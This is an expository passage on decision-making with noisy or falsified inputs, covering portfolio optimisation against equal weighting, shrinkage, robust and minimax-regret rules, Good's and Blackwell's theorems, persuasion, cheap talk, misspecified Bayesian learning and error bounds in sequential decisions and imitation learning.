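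In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 portfolio models with the "1/N" rule, which divides the money equally among N assets and uses no data. For each of seven sets of monthly returns, they estimated the models' inputs from a moving window, usually the previous 120 months, chose a portfolio and recorded its return in the following month. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division on the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation, or on the certain return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio's uncertain return.

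*1/N*, a 2006 draft by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, shows how an optimiser can magnify a small error. Two assets both have an expected return of 8 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio puts half the money in each. If the investor estimates the first asset's expected return at 9 per cent instead, the model's portfolio has 635 per cent of the money in that asset and −535 per cent in the other.

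The weights are absurd, but the loss is smaller than one might expect. The investor expects a return of 14.4 per cent and gets 8 per cent, but any mix of these two assets would have returned 8 per cent. Volatility rises only from about 20 to 26 per cent, because the two huge positions nearly cancel. With γ = 1, the extra volatility is as bad as losing 1.4 percentage points of return a year, which is much less than the 6.4-point gap between the expected and actual returns.

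The maximum is flat for moves of money between near-identical assets, but the optimiser can move so far that the loss becomes noticeable, and with many assets there are many such directions. If the covariances are known and the investor estimates the expected returns from T months of data, the average loss can be worked out in three steps:

1. Holding x instead of the best portfolio x* loses (γ/2)(x − x*)ᵀΣ(x − x*).
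2. An error e in the expected returns moves the holdings by Σ⁻¹e/γ, which makes the loss eᵀΣ⁻¹e/(2γ).
3. The errors have covariance Σ/T, so the average of eᵀΣ⁻¹e is N/T and the average loss is N/(2γT).

With perfect inputs, the investor's utility would be S²/(2γ), where S is the best attainable monthly Sharpe ratio. Equal division, with the best total amount invested, gives E²/(2γ), where E is its own Sharpe ratio. The optimiser therefore does better on average only if

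T > N/(S² − E²).

If S is 0.15 and E is 0.12, the investor needs about 3,100 months of data for 25 assets and 6,200 for 50. DeMiguel and colleagues used figures for US stocks and got similar results, more than 3,000 and 6,000 months. With 120 months of data and 25 assets, the average loss from estimation is about nine times the utility that perfect inputs would give.

Equal division does only slightly worse than the best choice because, like Dawes's equal weights, it stays close enough to that choice that results vary little. The optimised portfolio would do better with accurate inputs, but errors in those inputs can move it much further from the best choice. Adding assets makes this worse. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) explains that, in theory, a wider choice can only help, but in practice it means more quantities to estimate.

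The result does not hold for every market. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the study on six sets of returns running to 2023. No strategy beat equal division on all six, but on some sets, more strategies beat it than in the original study. For US industries, the basic optimised portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.06, against 0.22 for equal division. On a set that grouped US shares by company size and book value and added four market factors, its ratio was 0.42, against 0.19 for equal division. Li's *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N* finds that optimising does better relative to equal division when expected returns are high and differ widely between assets. Wide differences are easier to detect at the same level of noise.

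### Judging predictions by the decisions they produce

Murphy's distinction between a forecast's quality and its value applies to investment too. *On Portfolio Optimization* tests risk forecasts for both. It compares the forecasts with later variances and covariances, then measures the volatility of portfolios built from them. The second test requires knowing how the chosen portfolio performed. For many other decisions, nobody observes what would have happened under a different choice, so analysts use a model's predictions instead.

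Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found this practice in 53 of 55 *Management Science* papers that reported gains from data-driven decisions. They tested it on assigning refugees to cities with limited places so that as many as possible find work. Their synthetic data resembled a real programme, except that no assignment could do better than a random one. The estimated employment gain from a standard method was still about 60 per cent. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22 to 75 per cent.

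Analysts in such studies often defend their estimates by saying that the model is accurate on new cases, or that they used separate data for choosing the assignments and for evaluating them. Bastani and colleagues show that these defences are not enough, even together and even when the past assignments were random. The accuracy test covers people assigned in the old way, but the optimiser sends people to places where the training data contain few cases like theirs. Two models trained on separate data can share a bias in those cases. The optimiser picks assignments that look good because of this bias, and evaluating them with the second model repeats the error.

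If past assignments were random with known probabilities, analysts can evaluate a new policy without predicting outcomes. They look only at people whose random assignment matched the new policy's choice, and give more weight to matches that were less likely. This estimate is unbiased if they choose the policy using separate data, but with many possible assignments there are few matches and the estimate is very uncertain. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, researchers from one of the refugee studies made estimates of this kind, which supported a gain. In the simulation, an agency that believed the promised 60 per cent would have been disappointed but would have had no decision loss, since random assignment was just as good. It could still have lost money by paying for a useless system.

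### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the agent would have expected before seeing it. In the usual form,

adjusted value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean, with α = v/(v + s²).

Here v is the variance of true values among the options, and s is the standard error of the estimate. Noisier estimates have a smaller α, so they move further towards the prior mean. For the ten equal treatments v is zero, so all ten adjusted values equal the prior mean, and there is no disappointment if that mean is correct.

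Shrinkage does not necessarily improve the choice. If all estimates are equally precise and share a prior, shrinkage keeps them in the same order, so the agent makes the same choice with the same loss. The order can change when some estimates are more precise than others. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two treatments, and such treatments typically score 5, with a standard deviation of 2. A small trial estimates treatment A's score at 10, with a standard error of 4, and a large trial estimates treatment B's at 8, with a standard error of 1. Shrinkage adjusts these estimates to 6 for A and 7.4 for B, so the hospital should choose B.

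This adjustment also limits some manipulation, because adding 1 point to A's estimate raises its adjusted value by only 0.2. But a manufacturer who falsely reported a standard error of 1 would raise A's adjusted value from 6 to 9, well above B's, without changing the estimate.

Shrinkage may lead the agent to dismiss a truly exceptional option. If treatments vary with a standard deviation of 10, the correct adjusted values are 9.3 for A and 8.0 for B. A hospital that assumes a standard deviation of 2 will choose B and lose an expected 1.3 points. Berman and colleagues, who shrink towards the average of all the options tested, warn of the same problem. They add that a test with few options gives a poor estimate of v.

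They also tried other corrections, including cross-fitting, in simulated experiments with two options. Cross-fitting uses half the data to choose a winner and the other half to estimate its value, then swaps the halves and averages the results. This often gave a better forecast of the winner's value, but to avoid decision loss they recommend picking the option with the higher estimate from all the data. A manager choosing between two products should therefore use all the data to pick one, but may get a more realistic budget from the cross-fitted estimate.

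In the portfolio study, models that shrank expected returns still failed to beat equal division consistently. DeMiguel and colleagues note that a ban on short selling also works as shrinkage. In the two-asset example, a ban would make the investor put everything into the first asset. Volatility would then be almost the same as the best portfolio's, and the loss would fall from 1.4 percentage points a year to about 0.01.

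### Robust optimisation

An agent can also plan for its inputs to be wrong. In *robust optimisation*, it specifies a range for each uncertain input and chooses the plan whose worst result within those ranges is best. Planning for every input to be at its worst at once usually means choosing a plan that performs much worse when the estimates are right. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, let the agent set a limit Γ on how many inputs it assumes will be at their worst together, and so decide how much performance to give up for protection.

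Suppose a relief agency needs 90 tonnes of grain. Each supplier promises 10 tonnes but may deliver only 6. Nine suppliers are enough only if all of them keep their promises. The agency needs fifteen to be safe if every supplier falls short. With Γ = 2, it plans for at most two suppliers falling short and needs only ten, because 100 tonnes less two shortfalls of 4 tonnes leaves 92.

If each supplier independently has a 10 per cent chance of falling short, the plan with nine suppliers fails 61 per cent of the time. With ten it fails 7 per cent of the time, and with eleven about 3 times in 10,000. One or two extra contracts provide most of the protection, as long as the shortfalls are independent. But a drought, or a dishonest inspector who certified every supplier, could affect them all together. To guard against such a common cause, the agency would have to assume a much larger Γ and pay for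 more grain than it will usually need.

Choosing the ranges also takes judgement. *Learning Shortest Paths When Data is Scarce* (2026) describes methods that derive them from statistical tests on the data, so that the plan holds with a known probability. This guarantee covers sampling error, but someone who falsifies the data can shift the ranges. DeMiguel and colleagues also considered a robust portfolio model, which optimises for the worst plausible expected returns, and it too failed to outperform equal division.

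### Minimax regret

Worst-case planning can make an agent give up large gains to avoid small losses. *Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, instead compares each action with the best that the agent could have done in each state. The agent chooses the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Weber (2022), in *Relatively robust decisions*, uses an example in which three cautious rules recommend three different actions:

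| Action | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Payoff in state 3 | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Lowest share of best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 88 | 1/12 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 32 | 6 | 64 | 1/3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 96 | 1 | 11 | 1/12 |

An agent that maximises its worst possible payoff chooses A. Minimax regret selects C because missing the payoff of 96 would cause large regret. Weber's rule selects B, which always gives at least a third of the best payoff possible in each case.

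None of these rules uses probabilities, so an agent that follows them cannot be misled by false probabilities, but it also cannot benefit from true ones. If state 3 has a 5 per cent chance and the other two are equally likely, A has an expected payoff of 10.9 and C has 6.2. An agent that chose C to minimise its largest regret would have a decision loss of 4.6 points.

The rules also depend heavily on a few extreme payoffs, which makes those entries worth falsifying. Suppose C really pays 10 in state 3, but somebody has inflated the figure to 96. Minimax regret still selects C, although B actually pays more than C in every state. The worst-case rule selects A despite the inflated figure, but a false report that A pays 5 in state 3 would make it select B.

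## Inputs from sources that may lie

A collector is choosing between two paintings that look identical and wants to buy the original, which is equally likely to be either one. An expert who has examined them identifies the original 90 per cent of the time, but the expert's report reaches the collector through a dealer who sometimes changes it. A collector who knows how often the dealer lies can usually do better by using the report than by planning for the worst and ignoring it.

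A free input cannot lower the expected utility of an agent that acts alone and has a correct model of the source, even if the source lies. The manager who knew that the forecasts were swapped is an example. Lies can destroy some or all of the information in the input, but they do further harm only if the agent's model of the source is wrong.

### Why free information does not hurt a lone agent

In the proof, let P(e) be the probability of receiving report e, accounting for any lies, and let U(a | e) be the expected utility of action a after report e.

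1. An agent that ignores the report takes the same action a₀ every time. Its expected utility is Σ P(e) · U(a₀ | e).
2. An agent that reads the report takes the best action for each one. Its expected utility is Σ P(e) · max U(a | e), where the maximum is over all actions.
3. Because a₀ is still available after every report, each term in the second sum is at least as large as the matching term in the first.

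An agent gains nothing from reading the report if a₀, the action it would choose without the report, is still the best action after every possible report. Otherwise it gains something on average, but this depends on its model of the source being correct.

Philosophers usually credit this result to I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds an early version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and adds that Frank Ramsey had also anticipated Good in an unpublished note.

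In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) defined one source as more informative than another if, in every decision problem, an agent using the first could match any result achievable with the second. He proved that this holds whenever someone could produce the second source's reports by randomly altering the first's, without knowing anything more about the truth. A dealer who swaps the names on some reports without knowing which painting is the original alters them in this way. A collector who knows the dealer's habits therefore can't gain from the lies, and can't lose more than the honest report was worth.

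A dealer who can recognise the original might accidentally help the collector. If he changed every correct report and left every wrong one alone, the reports would always be wrong, and a collector who knew this would always buy the original.

### The cost of lies and the cost of misplaced trust

Suppose the dealer, who cannot tell the paintings apart, swaps the names with probability q. The report that reaches the collector is then right with probability

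0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.9 − 0.8q.

A collector who knows q follows the report when this is above one half and does the opposite when it is below.

| Chance q of a swap | Right if the collector trusts the report | Right if the collector ignores it | Right if the collector knows q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 50% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 50% | 66% |
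| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

A collector who knows q, the probability that the dealer lies, does worst when the dealer lies half the time, because the reports then contain no information. The same collector loses nothing when the dealer always lies. At q = 0.7, a collector who trusts the dealer is right 56 percentage points less often than with an honest dealer. The lost information accounts for 24 of those points, since even a collector who knows q is right 66 per cent of the time instead of 90. The other 32 are lost because the collector trusts the dealer.

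The collector's model of the source can be quite inaccurate without changing the choice. If the collector thinks the dealer swaps 10 per cent of reports, but the true figure is 30 per cent, the collector still follows the report and is right 66 per cent of the time. With an even prior and equal stakes, the collector needs to know only whether the dealer lies more than half the time.

An agent needs a better model of its source when the stakes are unequal. Suppose a doctor gains 90 points by treating an ill patient and loses 10 by treating a well one, and 30 per cent of patients are ill. Treating everyone averages 20 points per patient. If a test is right for 90 per cent of ill patients and 90 per cent of well ones, treating only those who test positive averages 23.6. If somebody then reverses 30 per cent of the results at random, the test is still right 66 per cent of the time, but a doctor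 who trusts it averages only 15.4 points because it misses too many ill patients.

A doctor who knows about the tampering treats everyone and averages 20 points. That is 3.6 points less than the doctor would average with an honest test, and trusting the tampered test would lower the average by another 4.6. With these stakes, trusting the test is worse than ignoring it once somebody reverses more than about 13 per cent of results.

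### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the agent loses no utility by waiting for the input or reading it, and if receiving it does not change the outcomes of the available actions. For example, a juror who reads newspaper reports about a trial may learn something true but lose their place on the jury. Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the unqualified claim is false, and examines the assumptions in Good's proof.

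Good assumed that an agent learns some proposition for certain. An agent that only half trusts its source may become more confident in the proposition without becoming certain. Graves (1989) proved in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that free information still cannot lower expected utility in this case, provided the agent updates by Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence.

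*Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the result can fail for an agent that has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose an agent can bet on a fair coin that has already landed out of sight, winning 3 points on heads and losing 2 on tails. The bet has an expected value of half a point, so the agent accepts. Then a witness names the side that came up, but the agent has no idea how often this witness tells the truth, so after either report its probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1. If the agent judges each bet by its lowest possible expected value, it now refuses and loses the expected half point. Before the witness speaks, this agent would give up part of that half point to avoid hearing the report. An agent that considered the witness equally likely to be right or wrong would keep its probability of one half and take the bet.

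### Influence without harm

A manipulator can change many of an agent's choices without lowering the agent's expected utility. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge scores 1 for convicting a guilty defendant or acquitting an innocent one, and 0 otherwise. The prosecutor scores 1 for every conviction. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. With no investigation, the judge always acquits and is right 70 per cent of the time.

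The prosecutor must report the result of any investigation honestly, but may choose how to investigate. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and convicts.

The judge now convicts 60 defendants instead of none. The verdicts are right for the 30 guilty defendants and for the 40 innocent ones who go free, so accuracy is still 70 per cent. The 30 mistakes are now innocent defendants who go to prison instead of guilty ones who go free. The judge's scoring rule treats these mistakes as equally bad, so the investigation has changed 60 verdicts without changing the judge's expected utility. With or without this investigation, the judge scores 0.3 points per case less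 than with a complete one, which would make every verdict right.

A judge who requires stronger evidence gets a more accurate investigation. Suppose a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the judge convicts only when guilt is at least 90 per cent likely. The prosecutor can then secure convictions in only a third of cases, and one conviction in ten is wrong. The judge still gains no expected utility from the investigation, because the prosecutor supplies just enough evidence to make the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting.

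The judge is safe only because the judge knows how the investigation is designed. A judge who wrongly thought the investigation infallible would convict everyone it incriminated. The prosecutor could then design an investigation that incriminates everybody, and the judge would be right only 30 per cent of the time. Kamenica (2019) restricts the theory of persuasion to decision-makers who understand how the information arises and respond rationally to it.

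The prosecutor also needs to know the judge's prior, which is how likely the judge thinks guilt is before seeing the evidence. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (Li and Lin, 2025) shows how a sender can learn the prior by watching a series of receivers who share it. The sender guesses the prior and designs a signal that would leave a receiver with that prior exactly undecided. The receiver's action then shows whether the guess was too high or too low, and repeated guesses narrow the range. The total payoff the sender loses by not knowing the prior from the start grows only with the logarithm of the number of receivers, and more slowly still when each receiver has only two possible actions.

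### Cheap talk

Most sources do not commit to a way of reporting the facts before they see them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this situation, called *cheap talk*, in 1982. In their model, a sender who knows the facts can send any message without penalty, and a receiver then chooses an action. The receiver cannot check the message but knows what the sender wants.

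Suppose the right boiler for a house has a size between 0 and 100, with every size equally likely. An installer knows the right size but would prefer to sell a boiler 10 points larger. If the owner believed every recommendation, the installer would add 10 to the right size. The owner would learn to subtract 10, the installer would then add 20, and soon the owner would learn nothing from an exact recommendation.

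A vague recommendation can still be believable when the installer has a motive to exaggerate. Suppose the installer says "small" for sizes up to 30 and "large" for anything above, and the owner buys the average size for each message, 15 or 65. When the right size is exactly 30, the installer's ideal is 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so neither message is better for the installer. The installer prefers to say "small" when the right size is below 30 and "large" when it is above 30, so both messages are honest.

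If the owner's loss is the square of the error in size, it averages 833 with no advice and 308 with these two messages. An installer with a weaker motive to oversell could use more categories. If the installer preferred boilers 25 or more points too large, no informative message would be believable. Whatever the installer's preference, the two may also settle into a pattern in which the messages carry no information and the owner ignores them.

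### Judging the source and updating beliefs

People who receive cheap talk must decide how far to trust the source, then work out what the message implies. Knapp and Stelzeneder (2026), in *The impact of misinformation on consumer choices*, designed an experiment to separate these steps. They gave out 200 envelopes, half containing $5 and half empty. Full envelopes were always labelled "$5", and each sender decided how to label an envelope if it turned out to be empty. A sender earned $3 if the receiver opened the envelope. Of the senders with empty envelopes, 57 per cent lied, so an envelope labelled "$5" contained the money with probability 1/(1 + 0.57), or 64 per cent. In a pilot that offered senders $5, 73 per cent lied, but the difference was not statistically significant.

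Receivers stated the lowest price at which they would sell an envelope labelled $5, and later priced a lottery ticket with the same chance of winning $5. Knapp and Stelzeneder treated the ticket price as the envelope's true value to that person, and the gap between the two prices as the error. One group got no help. Another learned the share of liars, a third could use a slider that turned any assumed share into the chance of finding money, and a fourth had both.

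The average error without help was $0.77. All three kinds of help reduced it slightly, by $0.12 to $0.18, but none of these effects was statistically significant among the 365 receivers in the analysis. These results are only weak evidence that help does not work, because the experiment had a 19 to 37 per cent chance of detecting effects of that size. Help seemed to work better for some groups, including people with the top score on a short reasoning test. Knapp and Stelzeneder call these comparisons exploratory, and they did not preregister the study.

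People's judgement looks better when averaged across all receivers. The average price was $3.16 for the envelope and $3.13 for the ticket, and the average guess at the share of liars was 56 per cent. As a group, receivers neither trusted the labels too much nor dismissed them. Even those with both kinds of help, who did not have to judge the senders or do the calculation, had an average gap of about $0.60. Much of the measured error may therefore come from people pricing the same gamble inconsistently. Knapp and Stelzeneder acknowledge that noise in the ticket prices would make the errors look too large.

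The errors cost little because the expected loss is the square of the gap divided by ten. Without help, the loss averaged 14 cents per person. False information can cost shoppers more. Knapp and Stelzeneder describe an experiment by Akesson and colleagues in which fake online reviews reduced shoppers' welfare by about 12 cents per dollar spent. Educating the shoppers removed nearly half of that loss.

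### When the agent does not suspect a manipulator

The receivers in the envelope experiment knew that some labels were false, but the agent in *Dynamic Information Manipulation Game* (Liu and Zhu, 2025) acts as if every observation were genuine. A hidden manipulator controls what the agent observes. The agent could be an engineer running a plant from sensor readings. The engineer gets one reading at each step, which is enough to choose an action but not to check whether the reading is genuine.

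Liu and Zhu prove a limit on how much the manipulation can change the agent's expected cost. They multiply the largest distortion of the probabilities at each step by a measure of the greatest cost that could have built up, then add the results across all steps. For a single decision, this resembles the earlier limit of δ × R, the probability moved times the range of outcomes. They call their limit tight, but mean only that it falls to zero when there is no manipulation, so the actual damage could be far below it.

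In one example, the further the manipulator's aims are from the agent's, the less its best false readings vary relative to their average. This suggests that an agent that can take several readings before acting may detect the manipulation by noticing that they are suspiciously alike.

### When more data does not help

A false belief can survive contrary evidence because the agent started out very sure of it. Brody (2022), in *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians*, models an agent that must decide whether a quantity is 0 or 1 from a noisy reading. In his example, a reading of 0.73 with a noise of 0.2 moves an undecided agent to 99.7 per cent confidence in 1. If the agent instead began with million-to-one odds in favour of 0, the same reading lowers its confidence in 0 only from 99.9999 to 99.97 per cent. But a second identical reading would reduce that confidence to 91 per cent and a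 third to 3 per cent, so enough independent readings will correct the agent.

An agent with a wrong model of its source can remain mistaken however many reports it receives. Suppose the collector asks 100 experts about the same two paintings, and every report passes through the dealer, who swaps the answer in 70 per cent of them. The collector still believes that each report is right 90 per cent of the time. If painting A is the original, about 34 reports name A and 66 name B. The collector multiplies the odds on B by nine for every report naming B and divides by nine for every report naming A. After 100 reports, the odds on B are typically more than 10³⁰ to 1. A collector who trusts one report is right 34 per cent of the time, but one who follows the majority of all 100 is right about once in 2,000 attempts.

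Robert Berk proved a general result of this kind in 1966. As data accumulate, a Bayesian agent's beliefs concentrate on whichever of its hypotheses is closest to the truth, even if all of them are false. The measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D = Σ p(x) · log[p(x)/h(x)],

where p(x) is the true probability of observation x and h(x) is its probability under the hypothesis. The collector considers only two hypotheses, "A is the original and the reports are 90 per cent accurate" and "B is the original and the reports are 90 per cent accurate". With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.91 for the first and 0.21 for the second, so the evidence drives the collector towards B.

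If the dealer swaps only 30 per cent of reports, the same overconfident collector ends up certain of the right painting. The collector's model of the dealer is still wrong, but the true hypothesis fits the data better than the false one.

A collector who allows for uncertainty about the dealer's honesty avoids false certainty, but more reports from this dealer won't settle whether A or B is the original. If 34 per cent of the reports name A, then either A is the original and the reports are usually wrong, or B is the original and they are usually right. The collector needs some cases with a known answer. Suppose later tests identified the original in 20 past sales, and the dealer's reports were right in 7 of them. That record is about 50 million times more likely if the reports are 34 per cent accurate than if they are 90 per cent accurate.

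An agent's own actions can also keep it from seeing evidence that would correct its beliefs. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo (2016) extended Berk's idea to agents whose choices affect which data they receive. In the equilibrium they describe, the agent takes the best action given its belief, and that belief fits the data the action produces best among the beliefs available to it.

Suppose a bakery with no costs sells an average of 30 − 2p cakes a day at a price of p dollars. The best price is $7.50, which brings in $112.50 a day. Because of a false market report, the owner believes that each extra dollar on the price loses one sale instead of two, so the owner models daily sales as A − p and estimates A from actual sales. At a price of $10, the bakery sells 10 cakes a day. The owner concludes that A is 20, which makes $10 look like the best price. Sales match the owner's forecast, but the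 bakery takes in $12.50 a day less than it could. A few days at $9 would expose the mistake, because the bakery would sell 12 cakes a day instead of the expected 11, but the owner has no reason to experiment.

Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii (2020) studied populations in which everyone learns by watching what others do but is slightly wrong about others' tastes. In their model, an arbitrarily small misjudgement of those tastes can eventually leave everybody certain of the same conclusion, whatever the truth is.

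### When accurate information does harm

Good's theorem assumes that nobody else reacts to the agent's information. *The Value of Misinformation and Disinformation* (Chang, Keblis and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1990 paper by Kamien, Tauman and Zamir on strategic problems in which more accurate information can reduce rewards.

A simple game shows how this can happen. A crowd will gather at either the beach or the park, with equal probability. Two food van owners each choose a place. An owner who is alone with the crowd earns 6, two owners there earn 2 each, and an owner at the wrong place earns 0. One owner chooses first, and the second sees that choice before choosing. If neither knows where the crowd will be, the second goes to the other place, and each earns 3 on average. If the first has a perfect forecast and the second knows this, the first goes to the crowd, the second follows, and each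 earns 2. The first owner would therefore pay up to 1 to be seen throwing the forecast away.

The harm comes from the other owner knowing about the forecast. If the first van's owner had it in secret, the second van would go elsewhere and the first would earn 6. Making the forecast less accurate can also help its owner. When both owners know that it is right 80 per cent of the time, the second van still follows the first, and each earns 1.6 on average. If a saboteur reduces the accuracy to 70 per cent and both owners find out, the second van does better by going to the other place, and the first van's average earnings rise to 4.2.

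Accurate public information can also stop people from sharing risks, as Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971. Suppose a flood will destroy one of two equally vulnerable farms, and the other will produce a harvest worth 100. Each farmer's utility is the square root of income. If they agree beforehand to split the surviving harvest, each has a utility of √50, or about 7.1. But if, before they can agree, a reliable forecast shows which farm will flood, the other farmer will refuse to share. Judged before the forecast, each farmer then has an equal chance of a utility of 10 or 0, for an expected utility of 5. Both would expect to do better if neither believed the forecast, because they could still agree to share.

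Chang and colleagues ask when a military leader gains from false messages between opponents. In their model, two groups of militants each see part of what an army is doing and tell each other about it. Each message has some probability of being wrong. The army is sure not to lose from slightly more frequent errors under the following conditions:

- The militants' payoffs are exactly the opposite of the army's.
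- Their policies are the best available responses to the army's, and depend only on what they currently observe.
- Errors are rare enough that those policies remain best.

Another result covers larger errors between exact opponents. It requires, among other conditions, that the worse messages be a randomly altered version of the better ones, which is Blackwell's condition again. Distorting the messages has no effect if the opponents would act the same way whatever messages they received.

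The gain can disappear when the two sides' interests conflict but are not exactly opposed. In one example, the militants' successes are always the army's failures, but the two sides attach different values to them. More communication errors between the militants then help the army in some situations and hurt it in others, because a mistake that hurts the militants may hurt the army even more. Poor planning can have a similar effect. In an example with allied units, some errors in their messages benefited their commander when the policy looked three steps ahead instead of four.

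In 10.1 per cent of 500,000 randomly generated games, the results contradicted the usual intuition that errors between opponents help a leader and errors between allies hurt the leader. This figure is not an estimate for real conflicts. Chang and colleagues also warn against distorting too many messages, because opponents who notice may switch to a more secure channel, which may leave the leader worse off than before.

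## Errors over a sequence of decisions

Over a sequence of decisions, the loss from a false input depends on the false belief it causes, on whether later observations reveal the mistake, and on how much the agent then loses in correcting it. A driver who follows a false road sign may notice at the next junction and lose two minutes, or may drive the wrong way for hours, even though the sign causes the same false belief in both cases.

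### The same small error at every step

The standard model of sequential choice is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state and the agent takes an action, which brings a payoff and leads to a new state. The probability of each possible new state depends only on the current state and the action. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later payoffs count for less. With γ = 0.99, a payoff 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of its full amount.

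The value of a state is the expected total of discounted payoffs from that state onwards if the agent acts optimally. An agent that knew every state's value could act optimally by looking only one step ahead. It would act *greedily*, choosing the action with the highest sum of the immediate payoff and γ times the expected value of the next state. Real agents have only estimates of these values, and false inputs can distort those estimates.

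Singh and Yee (1994) prove in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that if no estimate of a state's optimal value is wrong by more than ε, a greedy agent loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy, where γ is the discount factor. This tightens an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.98, which is 198 times the maximum error in any one estimate.

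For the proof, let L be the largest loss from any starting state. Suppose that in a state where the loss is L, the agent takes action b although a is best.

1. The estimates of future value enter the comparison multiplied by γ. By the reasoning behind the 2ε limit for a single decision, taking b once and acting perfectly afterwards would lose at most 2γε.
2. The agent does not act perfectly afterwards, because it keeps using the same estimates. From the next state onwards it loses at most another L, or γL after discounting.
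3. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

A loss this large can occur. Suppose a firm pays $19.80 a month for software that nobody uses, and can cancel at any time for free. The best policy is to cancel now, so starting next month with or without the subscription has a true value of zero. After reading a misleading sales message, the firm believes that starting next month with the subscription is worth $10 and starting without it is worth −$10. Keeping it then seems to be worth −19.80 + 0.99 × 10 = −$9.90, and cancelling 0.99 × (−10), which is also −$9.90. If the firm settles this tie by paying every month, the discounted total is $1,980, exactly the limit for ε = $10. If it discovers the error after a year and cancels, it loses only about $225.

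Calculating ε requires the true values, but an agent can find an upper limit on it by checking whether its estimates agree with each other. It recomputes each state's value from the immediate payoff and the estimated value of the next state. If no estimate changes by more than δ, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). The firm's estimate of $10 for starting with the subscription would change to −$9.90, and after this update cancelling would look better by $19.80. The check works only because the firm knows the monthly charge. If the message had also hidden that charge, the false estimates would have looked almost perfectly consistent. Singh and Yee extend their limit to cases where the agent's figures for immediate payoffs are wrong by up to α, which raises the limit by 2α/(1 − γ).

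They also warn that an agent can have a small loss on this scale without having come close to succeeding. Suppose a robot's only task is to reach a charging station that is worth 100 points and ten steps away. With γ = 0.5, the station is worth less than a tenth of a point at the start, so a robot that never arrives loses almost nothing by this measure.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

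Singh and Yee's limit assumes that the agent's estimates are about equally good everywhere, but many agents are reliable only in situations like those in their training. In *imitation learning*, an agent learns by copying an expert's recorded choices. Its actions determine which situations it meets next, so one mistake can lead to a situation the expert never faced, where the agent is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) derives a limit on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the number of steps.

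Suppose a delivery robot has learned from a human driver, and at each step on familiar streets it has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a wrong move. It loses 1 point for each wrong move. In one town, the robot is back on a familiar street at the next step after a wrong move. In another, a single wrong move takes it to streets the driver never used, and every later move is wrong too.

| Steps | Expected cost if the robot recovers at once | Expected cost if it never recovers |
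|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 |

Doubling the length of the journey doubles the cost in the first town and nearly quadruples it in the second. The cost grows faster in the second town because a longer journey has both more steps at which the first mistake can happen and more steps after it that can go wrong.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, limit how much worse an agent that imitates an expert can do than the expert. An agent that errs at rate ε in the situations the expert encounters can lose up to T²ε more than the expert over T steps. If the agent errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, the limit is uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert could recover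 within a few steps, u stays roughly constant as T grows, but if one mistake ruins the rest of the task, u can grow in proportion to T, which makes the limit quadratic again.

Their training method, DAgger, teaches the agent to recover. The agent drives, the expert gives the right action for each situation the agent gets into, and the agent trains on these cases as well as the original ones. Ross and colleagues report that DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

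Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that quadratic growth is avoidable. The T² argument holds the error rate per step fixed as tasks get longer, but longer demonstrations also teach the agent more. They train the agent to give high probability to the expert's whole sequence of actions. The chance that it departs from the expert anywhere in a run then falls with the number of demonstrations and does not depend on the length of the run. A run with such a departure loses at most T points, so the expected loss grows only in proportion to T.

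This result requires that the expert never acts at random and that the agent uses one rule throughout, chosen from a set that includes the expert's rule. For experts who act at random, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game fit the theory. When they scaled the total reward to be the same for every task length, the loss did not grow as the task got longer.

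More demonstrations reduce mistakes caused by inexperience more than they reduce mistakes caused by false inputs. If vandals have turned one sign in a thousand, a robot that learned perfectly from a driver who saw true signs will still take a wrong turn at that rate, and the losses in the table will still apply.

### Actions that cannot be undone

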